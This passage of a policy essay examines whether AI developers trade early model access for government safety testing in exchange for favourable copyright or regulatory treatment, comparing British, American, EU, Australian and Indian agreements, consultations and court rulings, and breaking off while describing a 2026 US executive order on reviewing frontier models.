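### What this means for Britain

The events of September are poor evidence that developers use access as leverage over British ministers. A British official confirmed that Washington had asked for the delay, and access returned after talks between the two governments. None of the press accounts mentions a British policy that had annoyed the companies, or a concession that persuaded them to restore access. If the Financial Times is right that Anthropic simply declined to share Mythos 5.1, the company may have been using access as leverage, but the lack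 of an explanation is not evidence that it was.

Developer leverage also does not easily explain what happened to the EU in June. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation, even though the EU regulates AI much more heavily than Britain does. The EU lost the offer days later because of the American export controls.

A developer's threat to withhold models would also be weaker than it looks. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, AISI could still test OpenAI's best model. A request from Washington, by contrast, could affect every American developer at once. And a company can't credibly promise Britain continued access in return for a favour if another government can overrule that promise.

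None of this rules out an implicit bargain. A minister who has just recovered access may be even less willing to risk it, whoever took it away. The American government could also grant or restrict AISI's access as leverage when it argues with Britain over rules for American companies, although nobody has reported that it has. The developers would then benefit from leverage they didn't control. A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing would remove their power to refuse, but in September it would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between obeying the law and satisfying the American government.

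## Do the testing agreements promise the companies anything in return?

None of the British and American agreements on early evaluation that governments have published or summarised mentions copyright or lighter regulation for the company that signs. The clearest written offer to trade access for favourable treatment is OpenAI's March 2025 proposal that companies should get relief from state AI laws if they share information and access with the federal government.

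The British agreements are memoranda of understanding, signed statements of intended cooperation that usually have no legal force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AISI at the time, published three on "AI opportunities" in 2025, with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The American agreements are known from two NIST announcements, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* in August 2024 and another in May 2026.

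| Agreement | What the company offers | What the government offers | Binding? | Text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with AISI; AI tools for public services; data on how people use its models | Joint work on public services, research data, start-ups and infrastructure | No | Yes |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Help using AI in government and business; possibly more technical information for AISI | Openings to use its models across government; possibly a part in AI Growth Zones | No | Yes |
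| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Priority access to its leading models for AISI and to scientific tools for researchers; engineering help | Exploration of Gemini for government departments; joint work on laboratories and datasets | No | Yes |
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Feedback on possible safety improvements; joint research | No | Summary only |
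| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Models for testing before and after release | Test results and shared information; joint research | Voluntary | Summary only |
| US with OpenAI and Anthropic, renegotiated by May 2026 | Continued testing; other changes unknown | Unknown | Voluntary | Summary only |

### Testing alongside public services and data centres

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the Anthropic memorandum on 13 February 2025. Most of it is about using AI to improve public services and help the economy. Its one paragraph on AISI commits the two sides only to continue their existing research on AI capabilities and security risks. It doesn't mention access to models before release.

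The OpenAI memorandum is even less definite. Under it, the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, including through a new programme for sharing technical information. It also covers the use of OpenAI's models in areas such as justice, defence and education, and the company's possible participation in AI Growth Zones, where the government wants data centres built faster.

Google DeepMind's 36-month memorandum with DSIT contains the firmest promise on testing, which is to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also covers a "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, and work on "AI-ready datasets" in fields such as fusion energy. Its wording on favours is also the most careful. DSIT and Google agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm the company in any competition for government work,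 and that neither side was making a financial commitment.

Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum, on research, with AISI. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say it includes shared access to the company's models, data and ideas, and joint publications on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. They also say the company had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023. Google DeepMind was therefore cooperating two years before it signed either memorandum, so it is unlikely that this cooperation was in return for the commercial plans in the first one.

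Some business did follow the memoranda. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic said the project built on its 2025 memorandum. Showing that this was a reward for testing would require evidence that DSIT would have chosen another company if Anthropic had refused to work with AISI. The memorandum gives a simpler explanation, since its first stated aim was to improve online public services.

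Civil servants were already using OpenAI's models in Humphrey, a set of tools for government work, when the government announced its memorandum with the company. One of those tools sorts responses to public consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. The memorandum can't have led officials to adopt the models for Humphrey, although OpenAI's earlier cooperation with AISI might have made them more comfortable with the company.

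Copyright is missing from all three memoranda. When Kyle signed the first, ministers were consulting on a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works to train AI without permission unless the owner had opted out. A minister who wanted to trade copyright policy for testing would be unlikely to write that into a public document, so the omission is weak evidence about what was discussed privately. The references to data don't address copyright either. Datasets on fusion energy are scientific data, not the novels and recordings at the centre of the copyright dispute.

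Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, published in April 2026, also covers both economic opportunities and safety (Australian Government, 2026). Australia had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025, so at least one government has refused developers on copyright and still got a cooperation agreement.

Combining these subjects creates a conflict of interest even without a bargain. In 2025 the same department ran the testing institute, promoted the companies' products in government and wanted their help with infrastructure. A severe AISI finding about Anthropic would have embarrassed the department, which was preparing to put Anthropic's technology on its website. This gave officials a reason to hope for mild findings, though nobody has shown that it changed any.

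### American agreements known only from summaries

The August 2024 agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these memoranda as not legally binding.

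The timing was convenient for opponents of state regulation, because California's legislators were about to vote on SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI opposed, as Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted. Sam Altman welcomed the federal agreement by saying, "we think it's important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI could point to its agreement as an alternative to state law. But the federal institute could neither vote on the bill nor veto it, and Anthropic had given the bill cautious support a week earlier. The announcement fits Yew and Judge's argument that voluntary testing can help companies resist regulation, but it contains no government promise to oppose the bill.

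By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both agreements. NIST said the changes reflected directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy. It didn't say which terms had changed.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, says CAISI's duties include testing for demonstrable risks, assessing foreign models and helping industry develop voluntary standards. They also include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The agency has since been renamed again, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists this last duty in almost the same wording.

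The agency's duty to defend American products against foreign regulators is valuable to American developers, and it could conceivably extend to foreign copyright rules, though Lutnick didn't mention copyright. But the duty covers American technology in general, so a developer that refused to share its models would benefit as much as one that agreed. It is therefore unlikely to be a reward for sharing them. The greater concern is that the same small agency also has to look for dangers in the products it defends.

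The Action Plan also posed a possible risk to companies, because it told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) suggested that CAISI's wider testing could therefore lead to new enforcement. A company negotiating only for leniency would have wanted to keep its test results from regulators, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic asked for that without seeing the agreements.

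The government has since made the agreements harder to examine. White House officials told CAISI to remove the May announcement while they finished an executive order on model testing, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration also declined to release key documents about its later voluntary testing framework. This secrecy may have more to do with national security than with protecting companies, but it leaves NIST's summaries as the main evidence of what the companies and the government agreed.

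OpenAI, at least, seems to value the arrangement. The Hindustan Times reported that it was among the companies that spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power. It later urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. A company that got nothing from testing would have little reason to do this. The benefit could simply be skilled testing and one familiar agency to deal with. But a weak agency that relies on a company for political support has another reason to avoid offending it.

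### OpenAI's offer of access for relief from state law

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for its Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2025), replied for the company on 13 March. OpenAI's first proposal, under the heading "Preemption" (federal law overriding state law), is a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government.

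Lehane wrote that the government would get "learnings and access, where appropriate, in exchange for providing the private sector relief" from state bills. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, and testing could take place on secure federal premises. Companies that joined would receive:

- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models;
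- easier routes to government contracts, including national security work;
- strong protection for any company information they shared;
- classified intelligence about threats, and tools to deal with them.

Lehane described the relief from state law in two ways that differ greatly in scope. He first referred to all 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. The detailed proposal covers only state rules "that focus on frontier model security", with SB 1047 as the example. Under the narrower version, a state could still regulate deepfakes or the use of AI in hiring. According to a footnote, any preemption would need an act of Congress, so neither the White House nor the testing institute could have granted it alone.

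The narrow version would still have been valuable to companies. If California required every large developer to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, a company in the partnership could ignore those requirements, while a competitor outside it would have to comply. Lehane called the partnership "purely voluntary and optional", but he didn't say how much access a company would have to give to get the exemption, or whether it would lose the exemption by leaving. A developer might escape a binding state law in return for testing that it could limit or stop.

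The proposal is a written offer of an explicit exchange, because it specifies the access, the favour and the connection between them. But Lehane made it openly, in response to a public request and for a legislature to debate. Governments often protect companies that cooperate. For example, a 2015 American law shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. OpenAI's proposal went beyond protecting the sharing itself, because sharing with the federal government would free a company from separate safety duties to a state.

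The case for federal control is reasonable, since many states could write conflicting rules and few could match the classified information available to federal testers. These reasons support one national standard for every developer, whether or not it joins a partnership. They don't justify exempting a company as a reward for joining.

Lehane explicitly proposed the route to contracts as an incentive to take part, so it deserves as much attention as preemption. Nine months later, British officials ruled out any such advantage in their memorandum with Google DeepMind. The US doesn't seem to have adopted OpenAI's suggestion either. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, almost ten months before NIST announced that either company had signed a testing agreement with CAISI.

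### What OpenAI asked for on copyright

In a separate part of OpenAI's letter, Lehane argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. His reason was that models learn patterns from the works and don't replace them. He also argued on security grounds that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

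Lehane mostly asked for government support in disputes elsewhere. He wanted officials to follow court cases and domestic debates and intervene where important principles were at risk, to check whether other countries were restricting American companies' access to data, and to open up more government data. He also wanted the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their rules on American companies. He criticised Britain's preferred text and data mining exception for letting owners opt out, which he said would create the same barriers as in the EU. Four months later, OpenAI signed its memorandum with the British government, which did not mention the disagreement.

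The copyright and voluntary partnership proposals don't refer to each other. Lehane justified both by competition with China and recommended all of OpenAI's proposals as a package that would strengthen America's lead, but he didn't make either conditional on the other. He did write that state AI laws might reduce the quality and amount of training data, so the broad version of preemption could also have helped OpenAI with training data. The narrow version, limited to the security of frontier models, would not have overridden a state law on training data.

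OpenAI did propose one exchange, but it involved data, not early model testing. Lehane suggested that the government digitise more of its paper records and that developers who used them could, "in exchange", help officials develop better policies.

### How Google and Anthropic's requests differed

Google also argued for fair use exceptions covering publicly available works so that it could keep training on copyrighted material, according to MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025). Google's three main themes were investment, modernising the government's own use of AI, and promoting innovation internationally.

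Anthropic asked for more government testing. *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a summary on an online forum, lists six areas:

- a stronger US AI Safety Institute and more government capacity to test models;
- tighter export controls;
- better security at AI laboratories;
- 50 gigawatts of power infrastructure, about 4% of American grid capacity;
- faster adoption of AI in government;
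- better monitoring of AI's economic effects.

The testing agreements promise the companies nothing on copyright or preemption. Anthropic had as much reason as its competitors to care about copyright, since authors were already suing it over its training data.

The three submissions don't fit a simple trade of testing for help on copyright. OpenAI had a testing agreement with the American institute and asked for help on copyright. Anthropic had the same kind of agreement and apparently left copyright out. Google asked for help on copyright more than a year before NIST announced their agreement. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and a company can also lobby through trade associations or in private. But if companies usually gave testing access in return for help on copyright, one would expect the companies giving access to be the ones asking for that help.

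Anthropic did use its testing partnerships in another way, to support its request for more government testing. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become more capable of supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It said it had found this in its own tests and confirmed it through voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes, and it cited the result as evidence that AI would increasingly affect national security. Government scientists had made the company's argument more credible without promising it anything. That may be good for the public if the warning was right, but it is also the kind of influence that Wei and colleagues' interviewees called agenda-setting.

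Anthropic later said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. It praised the plan's focus on infrastructure, government adoption and safety testing, but still wanted stricter export controls and transparency standards. Many companies and officials wanted more data centres, so the overlap doesn't show that Anthropic persuaded anyone.

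### The EU's published bargain

The European Union openly offers companies something for signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document those models, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

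Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other developers have to show it some other way. The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It said that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its power to fine developers began in August 2026.

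The same document therefore covers both copyright and outside testing, as critics of the British memoranda might fear, but its copyright chapter gives signatories no new freedom to copy. They agree to respect machine-readable opt-outs, to exclude websites that authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers, and not to bypass paywalls. The commitment on access for outside evaluators is in the safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models.

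Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. OpenAI signed only months after complaining to the White House about European opt-outs, though EU law required it to respect them whether or not it signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach.

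The Commission let xAI sign up to the safety commitments while rejecting the copyright ones. xAI got no exemption and still has to show in another way that it obeys the Act's copyright and transparency rules. The main difference from OpenAI's American proposal is that European signatories get an easier way to comply with a law that also binds their competitors, whereas OpenAI wanted participants to be exempt from certain state laws altogether. The European terms are also public, so anyone who thinks they are too generous can object to specific provisions.

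### Which requests the governments granted

OpenAI got much of the structure it had suggested. Lehane had asked for a single "front door" to the federal government, and three months later Lutnick made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact". Lehane had also proposed checking foreign models for back doors and malign influence, and Lutnick gave CAISI that task. The later agreements allow testing in classified settings. The resemblance suggests that officials may have read OpenAI's letter with approval, but they had their own reasons to worry about Chinese models after the developer DeepSeek's success that January.

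The testing agreements did not come with relief from state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in September California enacted its transparency law, SB 53. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order favoured AI companies whether or not they had shared their models.

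OpenAI nevertheless stayed in the testing programme and renegotiated its agreement. That is good evidence that it wasn't strictly trading testing for preemption, though the company may have kept cooperating hoping to get preemption later.

The British memoranda, the American announcements and OpenAI's letter contain no term that makes testing conditional on copyright treatment, and the EU allowed xAI to accept its safety commitments without its copyright commitments. Such a term could still appear in the unpublished American agreements, or in the working arrangements between AISI and the companies, which the British memoranda mention but don't reproduce. The case for a trade over copyright would have to rest on those unpublished documents, or on how ministers behaved when developers and rights holders wanted opposite things.

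## Has copyright policy moved the companies' way?

British ministers began by offering developers much of what they wanted on copyright, then backed away. In December 2024 the government said it would prefer to let companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. It dropped that preference on 18 March 2026, and less than four weeks later AISI published its tests of Anthropic's most powerful model. This timing is evidence against a trade of testing for copyright favours, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the government also held back from the changes that would have hurt developers most.

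### Why AI training raises a copyright question

Copyright lets authors, or whoever holds their rights, control who may copy a work. It protects how a work expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. A journalist can report the same facts as a rival newspaper but can't reprint its article.

Developers train frontier models on billions of pieces of text, images and sound, many of them under copyright. They or their suppliers collect much of this material with web crawlers, programs that visit websites and store what they find. The developer then downloads the material, cleans it and converts it into a form the model can process. Any of these steps can involve copying. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts missing words, and the process adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors.

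Developers argue that the finished model contains patterns and not copies. Google told the British government that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. Rights holders dispute this because models sometimes memorise material that appears often in their training data. A Munich court treated song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model as evidence that it had memorised them. Even if developers are right about the finished model, they made copies while training it.

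Making those copies in Britain without a licence generally infringes copyright, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main exceptions are narrow and include temporary copies made during a technical process and, since 2014, data mining for non-commercial research. However, each country's law applies only to copying done there, and the large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States.

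### What an exception with an opt-out would allow

A text and data mining exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. The British proposal would have allowed this for any purpose, including commercial AI training, but only with works the developer could lawfully access, such as free web pages or articles in journals it subscribed to. The exception would have covered only copying for analysis, so a developer whose model reproduced a novel for its users could still have infringed copyright.

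With an opt-out, owners can exclude their work from the exception by reserving their rights in a form that software can read. One existing tool is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. If a photographer adds this file to her own website but sells a picture to a newspaper, a crawler could still collect the picture from the newspaper's website unless the newspaper blocked it too. Oliver Ilott, the government's interim director general for AI, gave peers a similar example in January 2026, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026). If a blogger quotes a novel, nothing in the blog's code shows which paragraphs are the novelist's, so software can't determine whether the novelist's opt-out applies to them.

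The government could not predict how many copyright owners would opt out. If opting out were easy, owners might withdraw the most valuable works, and developers would still need licences for them. If it were difficult, the exception would work almost as if there were no opt-out, and individual creators would lose most because they have the least time and money to object. Several developers feared the first outcome and most creators feared the second, so the proposal had few supporters.

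### How Britain dropped its preferred option

The government consulted on four options between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025 and received 11,520 responses.

| Option | Share of responses in favour |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 10% |
| Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 81% |
| A broad exception with no opt-out | Lowest of the four |
| An exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |

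Most responses to the consultation came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so they do not represent public opinion as a whole. The 88% figure for compulsory licences in News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) covers only responses to the online survey. Still, the government had failed to win over either side.

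OpenAI wanted a broader exception. It said it could invest in the United States because American law protected AI development, and that a similar British law would give companies the certainty they needed "before investing billions of pounds". Google would accept a modified opt-out but also wanted a separate exception for research. Anthropic supported the broad exception, arguing that it would improve AI safety, reduce bias and help companies develop more advanced models in Britain.

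Anthropic apparently left copyright out of its March 2025 submission to the White House, but its consultation response shows that it cared about the issue. It was asking British ministers for help with copyright at about the time it signed its memorandum with them, 12 days before the consultation closed. If cooperating with AISI gave companies influence over copyright policy, Anthropic was well placed to use it.

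The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, also supported an exception with an opt-out. In April 2025 it warned that strict licensing rules could strain Britain's relations with the United States, where developers claim more freedom to train on copyrighted works. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells computing power to AI companies. Its warning was about pressure from Washington and didn't depend on any company withholding a model from AISI.

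The opposition was unusually well organised. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa led the campaign, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped*. The dispute spread to a data bill then before Parliament, which became law only after ministers committed to publishing a full report on copyright and AI. Stigler expected this kind of cohesive opposition to slow an industry down.

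In January 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the Communications and Digital Committee that it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model, the opt-out model". Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called the government's new approach a "genuine reset moment". In March the government announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward, and decided not to pursue it "at this time".

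None of the three developers got the exception it asked for. The law did not move towards the industry, so this case fails one of Carpenter and Moss's basic tests for capture. But the companies may have benefited from the 15 months when the government favoured changing the law. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation itself was creating uncertainty and harming the market for licences, since a developer has less reason to pay for something that might soon be free.

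### What the March decision left alone

Rights holders wanted more than the defeat of the exception, and the government disappointed them on two important points. First, some wanted British copyright rules to cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. Without such a rule, a developer can avoid British copyright law by copying the works in another country.

The UK government decided not to change the law on these models for now. It feared that some developers would withdraw from the British market or release new models late or with fewer features, and that British start-ups and other businesses that build on those models would suffer. Technology companies had given similar warnings in the consultation.

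This is a clear sign of the companies' bargaining power. The government depends on foreign developers for products that people already use, and it gave the possible loss of those products as a reason not to act, without any company having to make a threat. But it was worried about customers and the wider economy, not AISI's access to unreleased models. It may also have judged the public interest correctly, since losing useful software would do real harm.

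The courts could still tighten the law. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained or reproduced a copy of a protected work. The judge found no evidence that Stability's image generator did. Getty appealed, and Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) says a decision is unlikely before 2027.

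Second, rights holders wanted the law to require developers to disclose what they had trained on. An author who doesn't know whether a company copied her book can hardly sue the company or charge it a fee. More than 90% of those who answered the question agreed that developers should disclose their sources. Technology companies accepted the principle but wanted general commitments led by industry. They warned that listing every work would be costly, especially for small developers, and could expose trade secrets.

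In January Nandy told a hearing that the government had committed to legislating on transparency and had "not yet heard a reason not to do that". Two months later the government proposed to work with industry and other experts on best practice, which would inform "any future potential legislation". This was closer to what the technology companies wanted. Kendall had told the same hearing that many of the larger AI companies opposed disclosure rules as onerous, and that they would carry on in the United States, "where we do not have control".

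The retreat on transparency is better evidence of industry influence than what happened to the exception, because ministers postponed a measure they had said was right. It is not proof, since the government had practical reasons for caution, such as the burden on small companies and the difficulty of identifying copyright owners. It also left itself free to legislate later.

### Where British policy stood in December 2026

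The delay continued after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, had argued in May that best practice would not "promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, asked for a legal duty to disclose training material. The government replied in August that it would look at best practice as part of a review it had announced in March.

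By October it was unclear which minister and department were responsible for policy on AI and copyright. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, put that question to the minister for creative industries in a letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its review of transparency and other ways for creators to control their work.

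Burnham then convened a summit in Manchester for 30 October, where the organisers planned to present principles based on permission, attribution and enforceable remedies. Before the event, the law firm Lewis Silkin thought Burnham was unlikely to revive the opt-out exception. But by early December the government had not formally ruled out commercial data mining, according to a report by Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge. She said the technology sector was still lobbying for an exception. The March report had also left open a narrower exception, perhaps for scientific research.

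Two years after the consultation began, developers had no new right to copy works in Britain and no new duty to disclose what they had copied.

### American judges have decided more than politicians

Developers have gained more under American law, mostly through the courts. Under fair use, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the facts of each case.

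In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in California that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the authors' claims. The settlement covered past conduct and gave the company no licence for future training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He also wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. By March 2026 rights holders had reportedly brought more than 70 AI copyright cases in American courts, and the UK government considered the main fair use questions unsettled.

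The US Copyright Office also took a middle position. It concluded in a May 2025 report that some AI training would be fair use, but that copying huge numbers of works to produce commercial content that competes with them would not be, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. The White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked her dismissal to Elon Musk's interest in using copyrighted works for AI. If he was right, this would be strong evidence of industry influence. But President Trump had dismissed Perlmutter's superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report came out, so the report may not have been the reason.

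Trump sided with developers in July 2025, saying that nobody could build a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article or book a model learned from. But his AI Action Plan, published the same day, made no recommendation on copyright, although OpenAI had asked the White House to defend fair use. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that trained AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without consent.

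None of this fits a trade of testing access for favourable copyright policy. Anthropic's most valuable copyright victory came from a judge, who had no part in the company's agreement with the US testing institute. Trump's remarks would help every developer, including those that had not yet agreed to share their models. The dismissal of Perlmutter raises a question about political influence, but nobody has connected it with model testing.

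### Australia, India and the offer of investment

In Australia, companies have come much closer to offering something in return for a change in copyright law, but they have offered investment rather than early model testing. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026 Anthropic tied a $21.6 billion investment to certainty about copyright, and one politician called the proposal a "dirty deal", according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). That month, Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reported that the governing Labor Party was divided over the companies' request.

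In September Rowland's department showed rights holders two possible schemes, according to leaked slides described by IBTimes UK. Both would let developers train on online material unless its owner had opted out. Under one, developers would pay a central body or make deals with the groups that collect royalties. Under the other, they would have to make a set number of deals with rights holders but owe creators nothing more. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company could not build a training centre in Australia under current law. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, denied that this was an ultimatum.

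The official position had not changed by mid-November, when Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) described the exception as ruled out and paid licensing as under consultation. If Australia adopts an opt-out, it will have reversed its policy after companies publicly linked billions of dollars of investment to the law. That would be good evidence that investment influenced the decision, though ministers could also have decided that an opt-out was better for creators than unpaid training abroad.

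Companies have used the same argument in Britain. OpenAI mentioned billions of pounds in its consultation response. At the January hearing, committee member Lord McNally recalled that a witness from one of the big companies had just mentioned a plan to invest £5 billion in Britain, "and that always carries weight". Investment is a more natural offer than testing because ministers can point to the jobs and data centres it brings. A company that can offer investment openly has less need for a hidden bargain over testing.

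An Indian government working paper of December 2025 proposed letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access, in return for compulsory royalties. Creators would not be able to opt out. A central body would collect the royalties and pass them on to groups representing rights holders. Developers would get the broad access that OpenAI wanted in Britain, but would have to pay for it. The consultation closed in February 2026.

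### Comparing copyright decisions with access to models

If developers were trading early access to their models for help on copyright, we would expect them to restrict that access when British ministers disappointed them.

| Date | Copyright policy | AISI's relations with developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Government proposes an exception with an opt-out | AISI and its US counterpart publish tests of OpenAI's o1 |
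| February 2025 | Consultation closes | Anthropic signs its memorandum |
| December 2025 | Government reports 3% support for its proposal | Google DeepMind promises AISI priority access |
| January to March 2026 | Ministers admit a mistake, then drop the proposal | No reported loss of access |
| April 2026 | No change | AISI publishes its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| September 2026 | No change | AISI misses Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release |
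| October 2026 | No change | AISI reports testing the latest models, including Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's behaviour in the spring is the most informative. It had asked for a broad copyright exception and got neither that nor the weaker one. It then let AISI test a model that no other government body outside the United States could use. This is strong evidence against an explicit deal that made Anthropic's cooperation depend on the exception. It is weaker evidence against an implicit bargain, because Anthropic did not reduce access after an unwelcome decision. AISI did lose access in September, but pressure from Washington is a better explanation for that, since there had been no new copyright decision.

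But dropping the exception did Anthropic little harm. The company could still train in the United States and sell its models in Britain, and it had not wanted the opt-out version that ministers abandoned. A rule covering models trained abroad or a detailed duty of disclosure would have been a greater burden, but the government had imposed neither. Anthropic therefore had little reason to retaliate.

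Anthropic also had its own reasons to share Mythos Preview, such as free security testing and independent support for its claims about the model. It may have agreed to give access before 18 March, in which case the copyright decision came too late to affect that choice. And because the government had left its future copyright policy open, a company still hoping for an exception had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

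Someone who suspects a bargain could also read the same dates as support for one. Google DeepMind promised priority access in December, ministers softened their position on transparency in March, and Anthropic shared Mythos Preview in April. The favour would then be the absence of a disclosure law. But the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish a bargain from ordinary lobbying, or from a government that found disclosure difficult. Evidence that officials had discussed AISI's access while settling their position on transparency would help to do so.

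The EU's AI Act already imposes the kind of disclosure duty that Britain postponed, yet Anthropic still offered the EU access to Mythos in June 2026. This suggests that moderately burdensome copyright rules need not end a developer's cooperation, although the EU is a much larger market than Britain and so riskier to offend.

### Whether Parliament has asked about a trade

There seems to be no parliamentary record of anyone asking a minister or official directly whether access to models had affected copyright policy. The January hearing was an obvious opportunity, because Kendall was responsible for both, and Ilott had been the first director of AISI before taking charge of AI policy across the department. The peers asked them about opt-outs, licensing, transparency and Google's market power, but not whether developers had traded access for favourable treatment.

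AISI came up only briefly. Viscount Colville suggested that a regulator could hold developers' training data securely and tell rights holders whether their works were in it. When Kendall replied that the media regulator, Ofcom, already had enough to do, Colville suggested AISI. She said the government was open to suggestions but pointed out that the larger companies opposed such burdens. Neither discussed how this might affect AISI's access to models. Companies that now give the institute their models voluntarily might be less willing to do so if it could also help rights holders sue them.

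Dinenage's October letter contained six questions about copyright and related policy, none of them about testing. At the end of November, Burnham discussed the dangers of advanced AI with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and 10 Downing Street said he would speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI within days. Burnham was asking the companies to cooperate voluntarily on safety while his government had yet to decide what they would owe the people whose work they train on.

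## Who sees the US review rules and the newest models first

On 4 August 2026 White House officials told a group of large AI companies how the government would review powerful new models, and said it would not publish the rules. Companies that know the rules have an advantage over competitors that don't. That advantage would be a sign of capture if the companies had sought it, but so far the secrecy looks more like the government's choice than theirs.

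### What the June order set up

The rules carry out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a review with four steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how good a model is at hacking, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
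2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
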